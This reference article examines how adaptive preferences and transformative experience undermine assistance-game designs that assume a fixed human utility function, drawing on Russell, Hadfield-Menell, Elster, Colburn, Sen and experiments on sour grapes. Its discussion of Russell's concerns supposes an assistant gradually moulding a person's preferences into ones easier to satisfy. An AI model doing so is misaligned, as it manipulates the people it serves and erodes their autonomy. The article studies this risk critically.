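# Adaptive preferences, transformative experience and the limits of assistance built on a fixed utility function

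## Assistance as learning a hidden, fixed utility function

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, assistance is the problem of building a machine that acts for a person's benefit when nobody can write down in full what she wants. One influential family of designs treats her as having a single utility function, a set of numbers that represents her preferences. The machine cannot see the function, so it estimates the numbers from what she does and acts to achieve the highest score it can. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have developed this approach since 2016.

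Two bodies of philosophical work cast doubt on the idea that a person has a fixed utility function for an assistant to learn. Writers on adaptive preferences hold that people often come to want what they can get, usually without noticing. Writers on transformative experience hold that some choices, such as becoming a parent, change the standard by which the chooser will later judge them. How serious either problem is depends on what the assistance design assumes, so this section describes the design first.

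### Preferences, utilities and rewards

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, whatever its origin. Suppose Ines prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. Any three descending numbers represent that ranking, so 3, 2, 1 work as well as 100, 2, 1. Gambles narrow the choice of numbers. If we set coffee at 1 and water at 0, we can find the value of tea by offering Ines either tea for certain or a gamble that yields coffee with probability p and water otherwise. If she finds the two equally good at p = 0.7, tea has the value 0.7. We can then use these values to predict her other choices. She will take tea over a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of coffee, which is worth 0.5, but will take the gamble if the chance is 80 per cent, since it is then worth 0.8.

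Numbers that work in this way form a utility function. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the idea to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few conditions can be viewed as maximising expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. One condition is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying Ines's numbers by ten and adding five gives 15, 12 and 5, which predict exactly the same choices.

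Utility in this sense measures how desirable a person finds "anything from pizza to paradise", a phrase of Russell's that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*. It does not measure pleasure or moral worth. Russell has in mind preferences between whole future lives, and asks readers to imagine watching two films of their own future and picking one.

A reward function is the counterpart of a utility function for a sequence of decisions. It assigns a number to each step, and the value of a course of events is the sum of those numbers. If Ines's rewards match her utilities, coffee, tea and tea on three successive mornings add up to 2.4, while coffee, coffee and water add up to 2. Many models also multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that they count for less.

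A further assumption is that the value of a sequence of moments is the sum of their individual values, and a person's preferences may not satisfy it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) compares five moments worth 10 each with a sequence worth 0, 0, 40, 0, 0. The first has the larger sum, but someone may prefer the second. He writes that researchers adopted summation for mathematical convenience and justified it later.

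### Russell's three principles

Most AI systems follow what Russell calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. The model's weakness is that people specify objectives badly, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. In a 2019 interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, Russell gave the example of someone who asks for coffee. That person does not want it if getting it means emptying their bank account or walking 300 miles across a desert. The request is a small piece of evidence about a much larger set of preferences that the speaker leaves unstated.

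Russell therefore proposes three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine has one objective, to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

Behaviour here includes choices, commands, requests, and even silence and inaction. Russell imagines a separate predictive model for each person on Earth, and the principles do not call for one official list of human values.

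A machine that is unsure of its objective can gain by asking permission before it acts. If it treated its objective as complete, it would have no reason to ask, since any plan that served the objective would count as right.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned these ideas into mathematics. The title was also their name for the model, which most researchers now call an assistance game. It is a game with two players, a human H and a robot R, who receive the same reward. Its parts are:

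- a set of world states *s*, which both players observe;
- a set of actions for the human, *a*ᴴ, and another for the robot, *a*ᴿ;
- a transition rule *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ), giving the probability of each next state;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, of which one, θ, is the human's;
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), the same for both players;
- a prior *P*₀(*s*₀, θ), the probability of each starting state and parameter before play;
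- a discount factor γ.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of θ from the prior. The human and the robot both know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The transition rule then determines the next state. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

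The parameter θ represents everything about the human that affects how good an outcome is, so in effect it selects one reward function from a family. Because the robot's payoff is the human's reward, a robot that watches someone enjoy her morning coffee learns to make coffee for her rather than to seek coffee for itself.

A small example from the same work shows the effect of the shared reward. The human and the robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would then infer that she strongly prefers staples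 and make 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Making one of each lowers the reward from her own turn by 0.02 but raises the reward from the robot's turn by about 4.

Earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods, which infer a reward function from observed behaviour, could not model such teaching because they assumed that the person acted as if no robot were there. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses the same basic division of knowledge, in which the human knows the true goal and the robot must infer it.

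### One choice of drink

The robot learns by Bayesian updating: it multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what the person did, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a household robot meets Ines for the first time and has only coffee and tea to offer. It considers two values of θ, "prefers coffee" and "prefers tea", and gives each a probability of 0.5. It also assumes that she picks the drink she prefers nine times in ten and otherwise slips. On Monday she picks coffee. The probability that she prefers coffee becomes

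(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

If she picks coffee again on Tuesday, it rises to about 0.988.

These numbers also determine when the robot should ask. Suppose the right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and Ines's annoyance at being asked subtracts 0.05. After Monday, brewing coffee without asking has an expected value of 0.9, while asking first is worth 0.95, so the robot should ask. After Tuesday, brewing without asking has an expected value of 0.988, which is more than 0.95, so the robot should no longer ask.

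All this assumes that Ines has one fixed taste and that each choice is further evidence of it. The order of her choices doesn't matter, and a cup from three years ago counts as much as this morning's. Suppose she chooses coffee on twenty mornings and then tea on the next five. The robot puts the odds that she is a coffee drinker at 9¹⁵ to 1, or about 200 trillion to one, and treats the five teas as slips. Yet the record is 59,049 times more likely if her taste changed after the twentieth morning than if she preferred coffee throughout. The robot can't conclude that her taste changed, because none of the values of θ it considers represents a change of taste. Interviewing Dylan Hadfield-Menell on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan made the general point that Bayesian inference can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that leaves out the truth.

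### An unknown constant and a changing quantity

Russell argues against machines with fixed objectives, but he means objectives that are both fixed *and known*, which the machine takes as a complete specification. A critic can therefore object that assistance games fix the objective without misreading him. In the basic assistance game, the robot updates its estimate of θ with every observation, but θ itself doesn't change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define Θ as a set of "static reward parameters". More measurements always help when the unknown quantity is fixed, like the height of a mountain, but old measurements go out of date when it changes, like the height of a tide.

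Spizzirri (2025) argues in *The Specification Trap* that assistance games belong with every other method that optimises toward a fixed formal object, because they model the human's utility function as a latent variable to be estimated. The danger, he argues, is closure, which occurs when a specification stops responding to the process it governs. Assistance games avoid this only in part. The robot can keep revising its beliefs about the utility function for as long as the person keeps acting, which a hand-written objective does not allow, but the utility function itself is fixed from the start.

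Russell offers a partial reply in *Human Compatible*, where he argues that the three principles naturally accommodate changing preferences because they direct machines to learn and implement the current preferences of current people. The wording of the principles is consistent with this. But the formal model assumes a fixed utility function, and the theorems about assistance games are about that model.

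In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell says that whether θ can reasonably be treated as fixed depends on what it stands for. If θ is something like a person's welfare in the moral philosopher's sense, a constant is reasonable, but it is hard to believe that she observes it at the outset, and the link between θ and her behaviour may be extremely complicated. If θ is how she feels from day to day, the usual assumptions about behaviour are more plausible, but the assumption that θ is static is "just wrong".

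The issue extends beyond assistance games. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, say that existing alignment methods generally assume static preferences and that this assumption is unrealistic. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes the fine-tuning of language models on human preferences for the same reason.

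### Four assumptions

The phrase "a fixed utility function" runs together four assumptions that can fail separately. The names given to them here are this reference's own.

The stability assumption is that a person has the same utility function at all the times considered. In the game, θ has no time index because chance draws it once and the same θ is used to score every later step. Personally transformative experiences, which change a person's core preferences, values or sense of who she is, directly challenge this assumption. Adaptive preferences need not challenge it, because someone who adapted to narrow options long before the robot arrived may have a constant utility function.

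The independence assumption is that nothing the assistant does alters the person's utility function. In the transition rule, both players' actions affect the next state *s*′, but nothing affects θ. Carroll and colleagues remove the assumption by writing the rule as *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), so that the machine's action can change the person as well as the world. Russell concedes that real machines cannot help modifying human preferences, because they modify human experiences. Adaptive preferences make this concession serious, because if people come to want what they believe they can get, an assistant that widens or narrows their options also changes what they want. Steering someone into a transformative experience changes what they want more abruptly.

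Stability and independence are separate assumptions, and either can hold without the other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops stability but keeps independence. In its version of the game, the human's preference may differ in every round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot influence it. The paper gives efficient learning algorithms for this setting and proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well once preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Conversely, if an assistant shielded a person from every experience that would have changed her, her utility function would stay the same because of the assistant's influence.

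The availability assumption is that the person's utility function already ranks outcomes she has not lived through. The game includes this assumption in two ways. The reward function has a value for every state, and the human sees θ before anything has happened to her. Hadfield-Menell described a model that relaxes the second part, the assistive multi-armed bandit, in which she discovers θ by trying things. This model suits a child, or a visitor from a society without tea or coffee, whose first choice of drink reveals very little about what she prefers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also drops the common assumption that the human's way of choosing stays the same over time.

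Both models keep the first part, that there is a θ to discover. Russell defends it with the example of the durian, a fruit that some people find sublime and others compare to sewage. He had deliberately never tasted one and did not know whether he would like it. He holds that there was still a fact of the matter, based on who he already was, and that a machine that knew his genes might have predicted it. This is persuasive for fruit. But some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning that they teach a person something they could not have known without having them. The philosopher L. A. Paul asks what a person choosing such an experience could base a preference on beforehand. If the experience also changes the person, "who you are now" may no longer settle the answer.

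The authority assumption is that benefiting a person consists in satisfying her utility function. The game has no symbol for this assumption, which lies in the decision to measure the robot's success by the human's reward and to call the result help, as Russell's first principle does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, describes the broader view that preferences define human values as dominant in both alignment theory and practice. Of the model's assumptions, this is the one that adaptive preferences challenge most. Jon Elster's fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A robot could learn this preference without error and easily satisfy it by bringing no grapes, but better inference cannot determine whether that would be a kindness.

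### Russell on plasticity

Russell saw much of this early. *Human Compatible* lists assumptions without which, he says, there would be no point in continuing. One is that humans care about what happens, which he explains as having "roughly coherent and more-or-less stable preferences about the future". He adds that the plasticity of preferences is a serious philosophical challenge to the idea of provably beneficial AI. The slides for his talk *Provably Beneficial AI* list "plastic/adaptive preferences" among the features of real humans that the theory has yet to handle.

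He distinguishes preference updates from preference changes. A preference *update* occurs when a person learns more about preferences she already had, as when she tries durian and finds that she likes it. A preference *change* alters what she wants without giving her evidence about what she wanted all along, and his extreme cases are drugs and brain surgery. The two can be hard for a machine to tell apart because the behaviour can be the same in both, with the person avoiding something before and seeking it out afterwards. A model with a constant θ has to treat every such shift as an update or a mistake.

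Preference change is also puzzling in itself. Russell asks why a person who prefers A to B would ever undergo an experience that she knows will make her prefer B to A, since she would then choose B, which she now likes less. Yet he does not regard the plasticity of preferences as a defect to remove. *If We Succeed* points out that newborn infants lack the rich preferences of adults, so everyone who has such preferences got them through some process of change. Russell suspects that children acquire many of them by working out what would explain the behaviour of the people around them, a natural form of inverse reinforcement learning.

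He draws two difficulties from this for the design of assistants. First, a machine may gradually mould a person's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, which is a failure of independence. Second, it is unclear whether the machine should help the human of 2022, the human of 2035, or "some time-averaged H". His earlier answer, the current preferences of current people, gives little guidance when a decision taken in 2022 has most of its effects in 2035. Averaging also runs into the problem from the example of Ines and her drinks. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so doubling every number in the 2035 function leaves the later person's choices unchanged, but it can reverse which option has the higher average.

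## Adaptive preferences: wanting what one can get

Russell worries that a machine might mould people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. People also do this to themselves. The social theorist Jon Elster gave this process its standard name, adaptive preference formation, in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of a starving fox that fails to reach some ripe grapes and walks off saying they are sour.

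Elster had published a slightly different version of the book's title chapter as an essay in 1982. In both he asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice when those wants may depend on what people could get. The fox loses nothing he now wants if the grapes are kept from him, but he scorns them only because he is convinced he will never have them, so his scorn can hardly justify keeping them from him.

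An adaptive preference is one that a person has because she adjusted, usually without noticing, to the options she believed she had. The definition concerns how the preference arose rather than its content, so two people can rank every option the same way even if only one of them has adapted.

### A false belief or a changed desire

La Fontaine's fox says that the grapes are too green. They are ripe, so he is mistaken, but he may like ripe grapes as much as ever. In a preface to the 2016 edition of Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Richard Holton imagines a fox who makes no mistake about the grapes but stops wanting them, or comes to want not to eat them. Strictly speaking, only Holton's fox has an adaptive preference. Elster classes the error of La Fontaine's fox with wishful thinking and rationalisation, which change how someone perceives a situation but not how she evaluates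 it.

The difference can be stated in terms of expected utility. Suppose both foxes once gave a sweet grape the value 1 and a sour one the value 0. The mistaken fox still does, but he has convinced himself that there is a 95 per cent chance these grapes are sour, so he expects only 0.05 from eating one. Holton's fox knows that they are sweet but now gives a sweet grape the value 0. Good evidence that the grapes are sweet would lead only the mistaken fox to try for them again. An observer who only saw a fox walk away could not tell which of the two it was.

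Elster's 1982 essay *Sour grapes* describes someone who fails to get a promotion. He may misread the situation and tell himself that his superiors fear his ability. His preferences may change, so that he decides the top job was never worth having. Or he may deliberately rearrange his life to enjoy the leisure that the lesser job allows.

False beliefs and changed desires both relieve frustration at first, but they can have opposite effects later. *The American Soldier*, a study of the US Army, found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive hopes bred by frequent promotion. Elster suggests that soldiers may instead stop wanting promotion where it is rare and start wanting it again once it becomes common and fair enough. A planner might discount the frustration if Merton is right, because it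 would rest on a false belief. But if Elster is right, the frustration comes from a real want, and a planner who measures welfare by want-satisfaction has no ground for ignoring it.

### Processes that resemble adaptation

Learning also changes what people want. Elster considers a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city but prefers it after moving. He may have learned what city life offers, or he may have got used to what he now has. Elster's test is to send him back. If his old preference returns, he had adapted; if he still prefers the city, he had probably learned something. The test is rough, because an addiction can also persist after circumstances change, even though the addict has learned nothing. Addiction differs from adaptation because the craving comes from repeated use of one particular thing rather than from the range of available options.

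Elster thinks that preferences based on experience of both alternatives deserve more weight, and he considers letting people experiment before they commit themselves. But he thinks that people raised in the countryside every other year would "have less substance as persons", even though they would be better informed when choosing between town and country.

In precommitment, people restrict their options because of what they already want. Some people, for example, marry partly to stop themselves from leaving on a whim. In adaptation, people want what they do because their options are limited. Precommitment can turn into adaptation, since a couple who married to protect their love may later stay in love only because leaving has become so hard.

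Manipulation requires someone else who intends the change. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but Elster, following the historian Paul Veyne, doubts that the rulers produced this contentment. He thinks the subjects adapt because constant frustration is painful for them, and that the benefit to the rulers is a side effect.

In character planning, the process most similar to adaptation, a person notices that she is frustrated, understands why and sets out to change her own desires. Stoics and Buddhists recommend it. Elster says that the planner acts on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have, whereas a drive changes the adapter's desires without his awareness. He also expects that planners will tend to think better of what they can have, while adapters will tend to think worse of what they can't. In a disappointing marriage, for example, a planner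 might cultivate the spouse's good points, while an adapter might dwell on the defects of the people who turned him down. Adapters also tend to adjust too far and want less than they could get.

Elster calls the opposite of sour grapes counteradaptive preference, as when someone in Paris would rather live in London and, once in London, would rather live in Paris. Elster uses an example from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker to show how destructive this can be. A person owns two goods and always most wants more of whichever he has less of. He starts with (1/2, 3/2) and accepts (3/4, 1/2) because it gives him more of the first good, which was scarcer. For the same reason he then accepts (1/4, 3/4), and then (3/8, 1/4). He regards every exchange as an improvement, but his total holding falls from 2 to 1.25, then 1, then 0.625.

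A very conservative person could make the opposite mistake. If he were offered the same exchanges in reverse, he would refuse them all, because each would take away some of what he has most of. Elster considers such conservatism similar to adaptation.

### Looking for adaptation in the preferences themselves

If adaptation is a matter of history, a list of someone's present preferences may not reveal it. Elster accepts this and concludes that ethics needs information about the past, but he also offers some indirect evidence. If someone wants to do something she can do, and knows she is free not to do it, then necessity did not produce the want. Someone who wants many things she cannot have has probably not adapted her wants to her options. But if the best thing a person can get is also what she would choose from everything imaginable, we have some reason to suspect adaptation.

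He tentatively adds a condition that autonomous preferences should meet. When a person's set of available options changes, she should not go from strictly preferring *x* to *y* to strictly preferring *y* to *x*, for any outcomes *x* and *y*. The condition allows a strict preference to become indifference, and indifference to become a strict preference. For example, when the fox gives up on grapes, he has no reason to reverse his ranking of raspberries and strawberries.

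Elster gives the example of a free civilian who might rank freedom first, life as a prisoner in a concentration camp second and life as a camp guard last. Once inside the camp, where he can no longer have freedom, he might rank the guard's life first, freedom second and the prisoner's life last. If he instead became indifferent between freedom and the life of a prisoner, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would see "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

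The condition can misclassify preferences in both directions. Someone who deliberately learns to love a second career, or who tries it and discovers its merits, may end up honestly preferring it to the first. That is a strict reversal, so it fails the condition, while a person whose longing fades into indifference without any thought on her part passes. The condition also requires observations from before and after a change of options, because a record of choices from a single, unchanging set of options cannot show whether those options shaped what the person wants.

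### The case against want-satisfaction

Elster's target is utilitarianism in the form that measures a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. This is the authority assumption of the previous section applied to a whole society. Holton summarises the case against it as two complaints, of which one is that the measure gives no guidance. Its premises can be set out as follows:

1. The best policy is the one that best satisfies the wants of the people who live under it.
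2. Policies affect what people can get, and people's wants adjust to what they believe they can get.
3. In the extreme case the adjustment is complete, so that under any policy people want exactly what it gives them.
4. In that case every policy satisfies people's wants completely, and the measure cannot rank one policy above another.

The conclusion follows only in the extreme case of complete adaptation, which no population fits. People do not get used to starvation as they do to a dull job. If adaptation is partial, judging policies by want-satisfaction still rules some out, though it may underestimate the harm where people adapt most.

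The other complaint does not depend on complete adaptation. Suppose the fox has stopped wanting grapes and gets none. His want is satisfied, yet it seems he would have been better off with the grapes. If so, satisfying wants cannot be all that matters. The argument rests on this judgement about the case, which someone who believes that welfare consists only in satisfying wants can reject. Elster's own objection is that the fox's preference is not autonomous. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes this objection from those of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum.

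Elster develops both complaints using the example of the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He imagines three states of society: *x* is pre-industrial, *y* is industrial, and *z* is an industrial society whose benefits are larger or reach more people. People in *x* have wants that suit life in *x*. Industrialisation then raises their wants faster than it raises their means of satisfying them. The totals below are invented, but they meet all his conditions.

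| Total want-satisfaction, judged by | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| pre-industrial wants | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| industrial wants | 4 | 8 | 12 |

People with pre-industrial wants rank *x* highest of the three, while people with industrial wants rank *z* first, *y* second and *x* last. Yet people were more satisfied in *x* with their old wants, at 10, than they are in *y* with their new ones, at 8, even though they would now be miserable without the new things they have in *y*.

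An ordinal utilitarian, who uses only people's rankings, cannot say whether Britain should have industrialised. People ranked pre-industrial life higher before the change and industrial life higher after it, and the ordinal utilitarian has no basis for choosing between the two sets of rankings. A cardinal utilitarian, who thinks that amounts of satisfaction can be compared and added, must recommend staying pre-industrial if that life gives 10 units of satisfaction and industrial life gives 8. Elster finds this unacceptable. He holds that the smallest loss of welfare cannot always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy, and he compares making people content through adaptation to handing out tranquillisers. He also cites Friedrich Engels, who thought pre-industrial life cosy but "not worthy of human beings".

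The failure of the ordinal version follows from the set-up. The case against the cardinal version depends on an intuition about autonomy, and a determined utilitarian could accept the recommendation. Elster also notes that some of the frustration in *y* might come from unrealistic expectations of getting ahead, as Merton thought it did in the army. The utilitarian could discount that part and argue that people in *y* would have been better off than people in *x* if their expectations had been accurate. In the table, correcting the total from 8 to 11 would remove the conflict. Elster doubts that accurate expectations would have made so much difference, and that a moral theory should depend on such a fact. But he has limited confidence in either reply and admits that this leaves a gap in his argument.

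*Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) offers a different answer, from economics, to the charge that changing preferences leave no guidance. It considers sequences of changes in which people judge each step an improvement by the preferences they have at the time. Von Weizsäcker proves that such a sequence never leads back to its starting point if preferences are adaptive in his sense and also meet conditions of continuity, non-satiation and regularity. Even without fixed preferences, there is then a single scale on which *y* ranks above *x* whenever a series of such improvements leads from *x* to *y*. But non-satiation ordinarily means that people always want more of something, which excludes anyone whose wants have shrunk to exactly what he has. A ranking based on what people would accept at each step also does not address Elster's complaint about autonomy.

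### What is wrong with adapting

If Elster objects to adaptation because it undermines autonomy, he needs an account of autonomy, but he admits that he cannot define it. In the book he treats desires as autonomous if they did not arise through any of a short list of suspect mechanisms. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, replies that this is circular, because we must already know what is wrong with the mechanisms to know which ones belong on the list. The problem is sharpest for character planning, which Elster approves of even though it also changes a person's wants because her options are limited.

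Suppose Marta and Jonas both want to be airline pilots, and both permanently fail the medical examination. Marta thinks it over and decides that there is no point in spending her life longing to fly. She trains as an aircraft engineer, seeks out people who love the work and learns to see what they see in it. Two years later she no longer misses flying. Jonas never decides to change what he wants, but two years later he doesn't want to fly either. He says that pilots are bus drivers in uniform and that the doctors did him a favour. Colburn finds three ways in Elster's writings to distinguish character planning, like Marta's, from adaptation, like Jonas's, and rejects all three.

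Elster sometimes calls adaptation a purely causal process. But Marta's change has causes too, including the examination, her decision and the company she kept. Unless character planning escapes ordinary causation, which Elster does not argue, this criterion does not distinguish Marta from Jonas.

He also says that adaptation is unconscious. That separates Jonas from Marta, but it is far too broad as a test. People rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy, and Colburn points out that it would be odd to see eating and sleeping as threats to autonomy. Marta probably also came to like some things about aircraft hangars without planning to.

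Elster's remaining suggestion is that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas higher-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, guide character planning. This criterion classifies Marta and Jonas correctly, because she wanted to be rid of a desire and he did not. Colburn takes a counterexample from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, and she wants to be free of such disobedient feelings. Her higher-order preference may itself have formed because her options were narrow. Similarly, if Marta gave up flying because she had learned to be ashamed of ambition in a woman, the criterion would still classify her change as character planning. The criterion can also classify a preference as adaptive when it is not. Someone who is always hungry may knowingly cultivate a taste for cheap food so that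 she can eat more. An ordinary desire drives the change, but it does not resemble sour grapes.

Colburn's own answer is that adaptation is covert, meaning that the true explanation of the preference is necessarily hidden from the person. If she saw it, it would no longer be the explanation. His model case is a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. Members of the audience leave wanting ice cream and think they want it for its taste. If they learn about the advertisements, they either find their own reasons for wanting it or come to see the desire as an alien craving. Either way, the advertisement alone no longer explains a desire they sincerely hold.

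This matters to autonomy, which Colburn defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to endorse her values if she reflects on them, and her reflection must be free of influences that take the decision away from her. Covert influence violates the second condition. Jonas explains his indifference by saying that pilots are bus drivers, but he could no longer offer that as his reason if he saw that he believes it only because he failed the examination. Marta, by contrast, can give the true explanation of her change and stand by it. If hidden shame explains why she wanted to change, that higher-order preference can count as adaptive under Colburn's criterion, but not under the criterion of drives.

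Colburn's argument works better for the mistaken fox than for Holton's fox. Suppose Jonas makes no claims about pilots and has simply stopped wanting to fly. A friend tells him that he lost the desire because he failed the examination. He thinks about it and agrees, but still doesn't want to fly. Jonas now knows the explanation, and it still seems correct, so it was never *necessarily* hidden, although this looks like a clear case of adaptation. Colburn might answer that Jonas's acceptance now supports the preference, as new reasons can support the taste for ice cream. But then telling people how they adapted could make their preferences autonomous, which is a much milder diagnosis than Elster's.

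Openness alone does not make character planning good either. Colburn notes the philosopher David Zimmerman's worry that Elster cannot distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which a person with very few options consciously gets rid of every desire that makes her unhappy. A prisoner who trains himself to want nothing does so in full knowledge. Colburn claims only that character planning *can* support autonomy, and that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence. He leaves open whether that freedom is sufficient.

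Luc Bovens distinguishes adaptation from character planning by what the preferences are about. On his account, as Colburn reports it, an adapter changes his mind about a particular thing without reconsidering the kind of thing it is, while a character planner can also revise the reasons behind her ranking. Jonas may still admire skill, travel and responsibility in every job except the one he cannot have, so his low opinion of pilots fits badly with his other values. Marta's preference for engineering comes with a new appreciation of what engineers do. Zimmerman objects that the focus on content leaves out important kinds of adaptation, and Colburn agrees. If Jonas gradually and unknowingly stopped caring about skill and travel as well, his preferences would fit together even though he had adapted more thoroughly.

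### Experiments on sour grapes

Several experiments test whether people adjust their preferences to what they are likely to get. For *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each questionnaire described one of five forecasts from a group of experts, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. Respondents then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable each man's victory would be.

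Republicans and Democrats both rated a candidate's victory as more desirable when the forecast gave it a higher probability. This held for the opposing candidate as well as their own, although the trend in Democrats' ratings of Bush fell just short of statistical significance. People without a party showed no such trend.

A forecast of votes also tells people what others think, so the ratings might reflect conformity. The second experiment avoided this problem. In it, 203 Stanford students were told that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. The change was either very large or small, and either an increase or a decrease. Students rated a large decrease as less attractive when it was less likely, and a large increase as less unattractive when it was more likely. The stated probability did not affect their ratings of small changes. The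 paper concludes that people rationalise only outcomes that matter to them, which fits Elster's view that adaptation relieves frustration.

Both experiments compared separate groups of people who had read different forecasts, so neither tracked how any one person's wants changed. The effects were also shifts of degree, not the reversals that Elster's condition is meant to identify. Party affected the election ratings far more than the forecast did, and students always rated a fee cut above a fee rise.

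Failure has a similar effect on what people expect to enjoy. *Greener grass or sour grapes* (Pedersen, 2020) describes six experiments by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent, with 1,304 participants in all. In five of them, participants took a practice round of a cognitive test and received good or poor feedback at random; the other used feedback on academic performance. Participants who received poor feedback expected less happiness from a future top result than those who received good feedback did. But when the experimenters gave everyone a top score on the real test, both groups were equally happy. The effect appeared in the United States and Norway, including in two preregistered replications. The main exception was people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them.

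Sjåstad and his colleagues connect their findings with adaptive preferences, but their participants resemble the fox who is mistaken about the grapes, because they underestimated how good success would feel and enjoyed it as much as anyone when they succeeded. This error can still do lasting harm, because someone who expects little from success may never try again and so never discover the mistake.

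The oldest line of research tests whether choosing changes what people like. In Jack Brehm's free-choice experiment, introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. For decades psychologists took this "spreading" as evidence that people change their attitudes to justify a choice. Many explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes, which Elster also proposes as one mechanism behind sour grapes.

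Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the design can produce spreading even if nobody's liking changes. Suppose a person's true liking is 7 for one poster and 5 for another, but she carelessly rates both 6 at first. She will probably choose the poster she really prefers, and if her second ratings are accurate, the two will seem to have moved apart by 2 points. If people in her position choose the poster they really prefer 80 per cent of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points, although no one's liking has changed. Izuma and Murayama explain in *Choice-induced preference change in the free-choice paradigm* that the choice carries information about preferences that the first ratings missed.

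One remedy is to have a second group rate everything twice before choosing. In the poster example, this group would also show a spread of 1.2 points, which its later choices cannot have caused. Only a larger spread in the group that chose after the first rating and before the second would be evidence of a real change.

In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is false as stated, though a version holds in a special case. They also pointed out that spreading occurs in blind-choice experiments, where people choose without seeing which option they are picking and so cannot reveal an existing preference. *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014), an earlier response to the criticism, reached the conclusion in its title. Choosing therefore probably changes how much people like the options, but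 some of the spread in the older experiments may have come from noisy ratings. These experiments are only indirect evidence about the fox, because he never chose to give up the grapes.

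## Whether satisfying an adapted preference benefits the person

Under the authority assumption, an assistant benefits a person by satisfying her utility function. If she has stopped wanting what she cannot get, the assistant can meet that standard while doing very little for her. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) argues that calling this a benefit would often be a mistake. Writing about women in poor households, he objects to measuring how well a life is going by happiness or satisfied desire. People who have always lived with inequality may know of no alternative and may accept the established order as legitimate. It then makes sense for them to enjoy small mercies and want only what seems feasible, because this spares them disappointment. They are still underfed and overworked, but a measure of happiness or desire hardly shows it.

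### What contentment is evidence of

Sen's best-known illustration comes from a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. The survey appears to be the one Lal and Seal (1949) published as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. According to Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development*, 45.6 per cent of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, all of whom chose "ill". Yet widows in India tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction, and that a utilitarian who relies on their answers treats distorted reports as authoritative.

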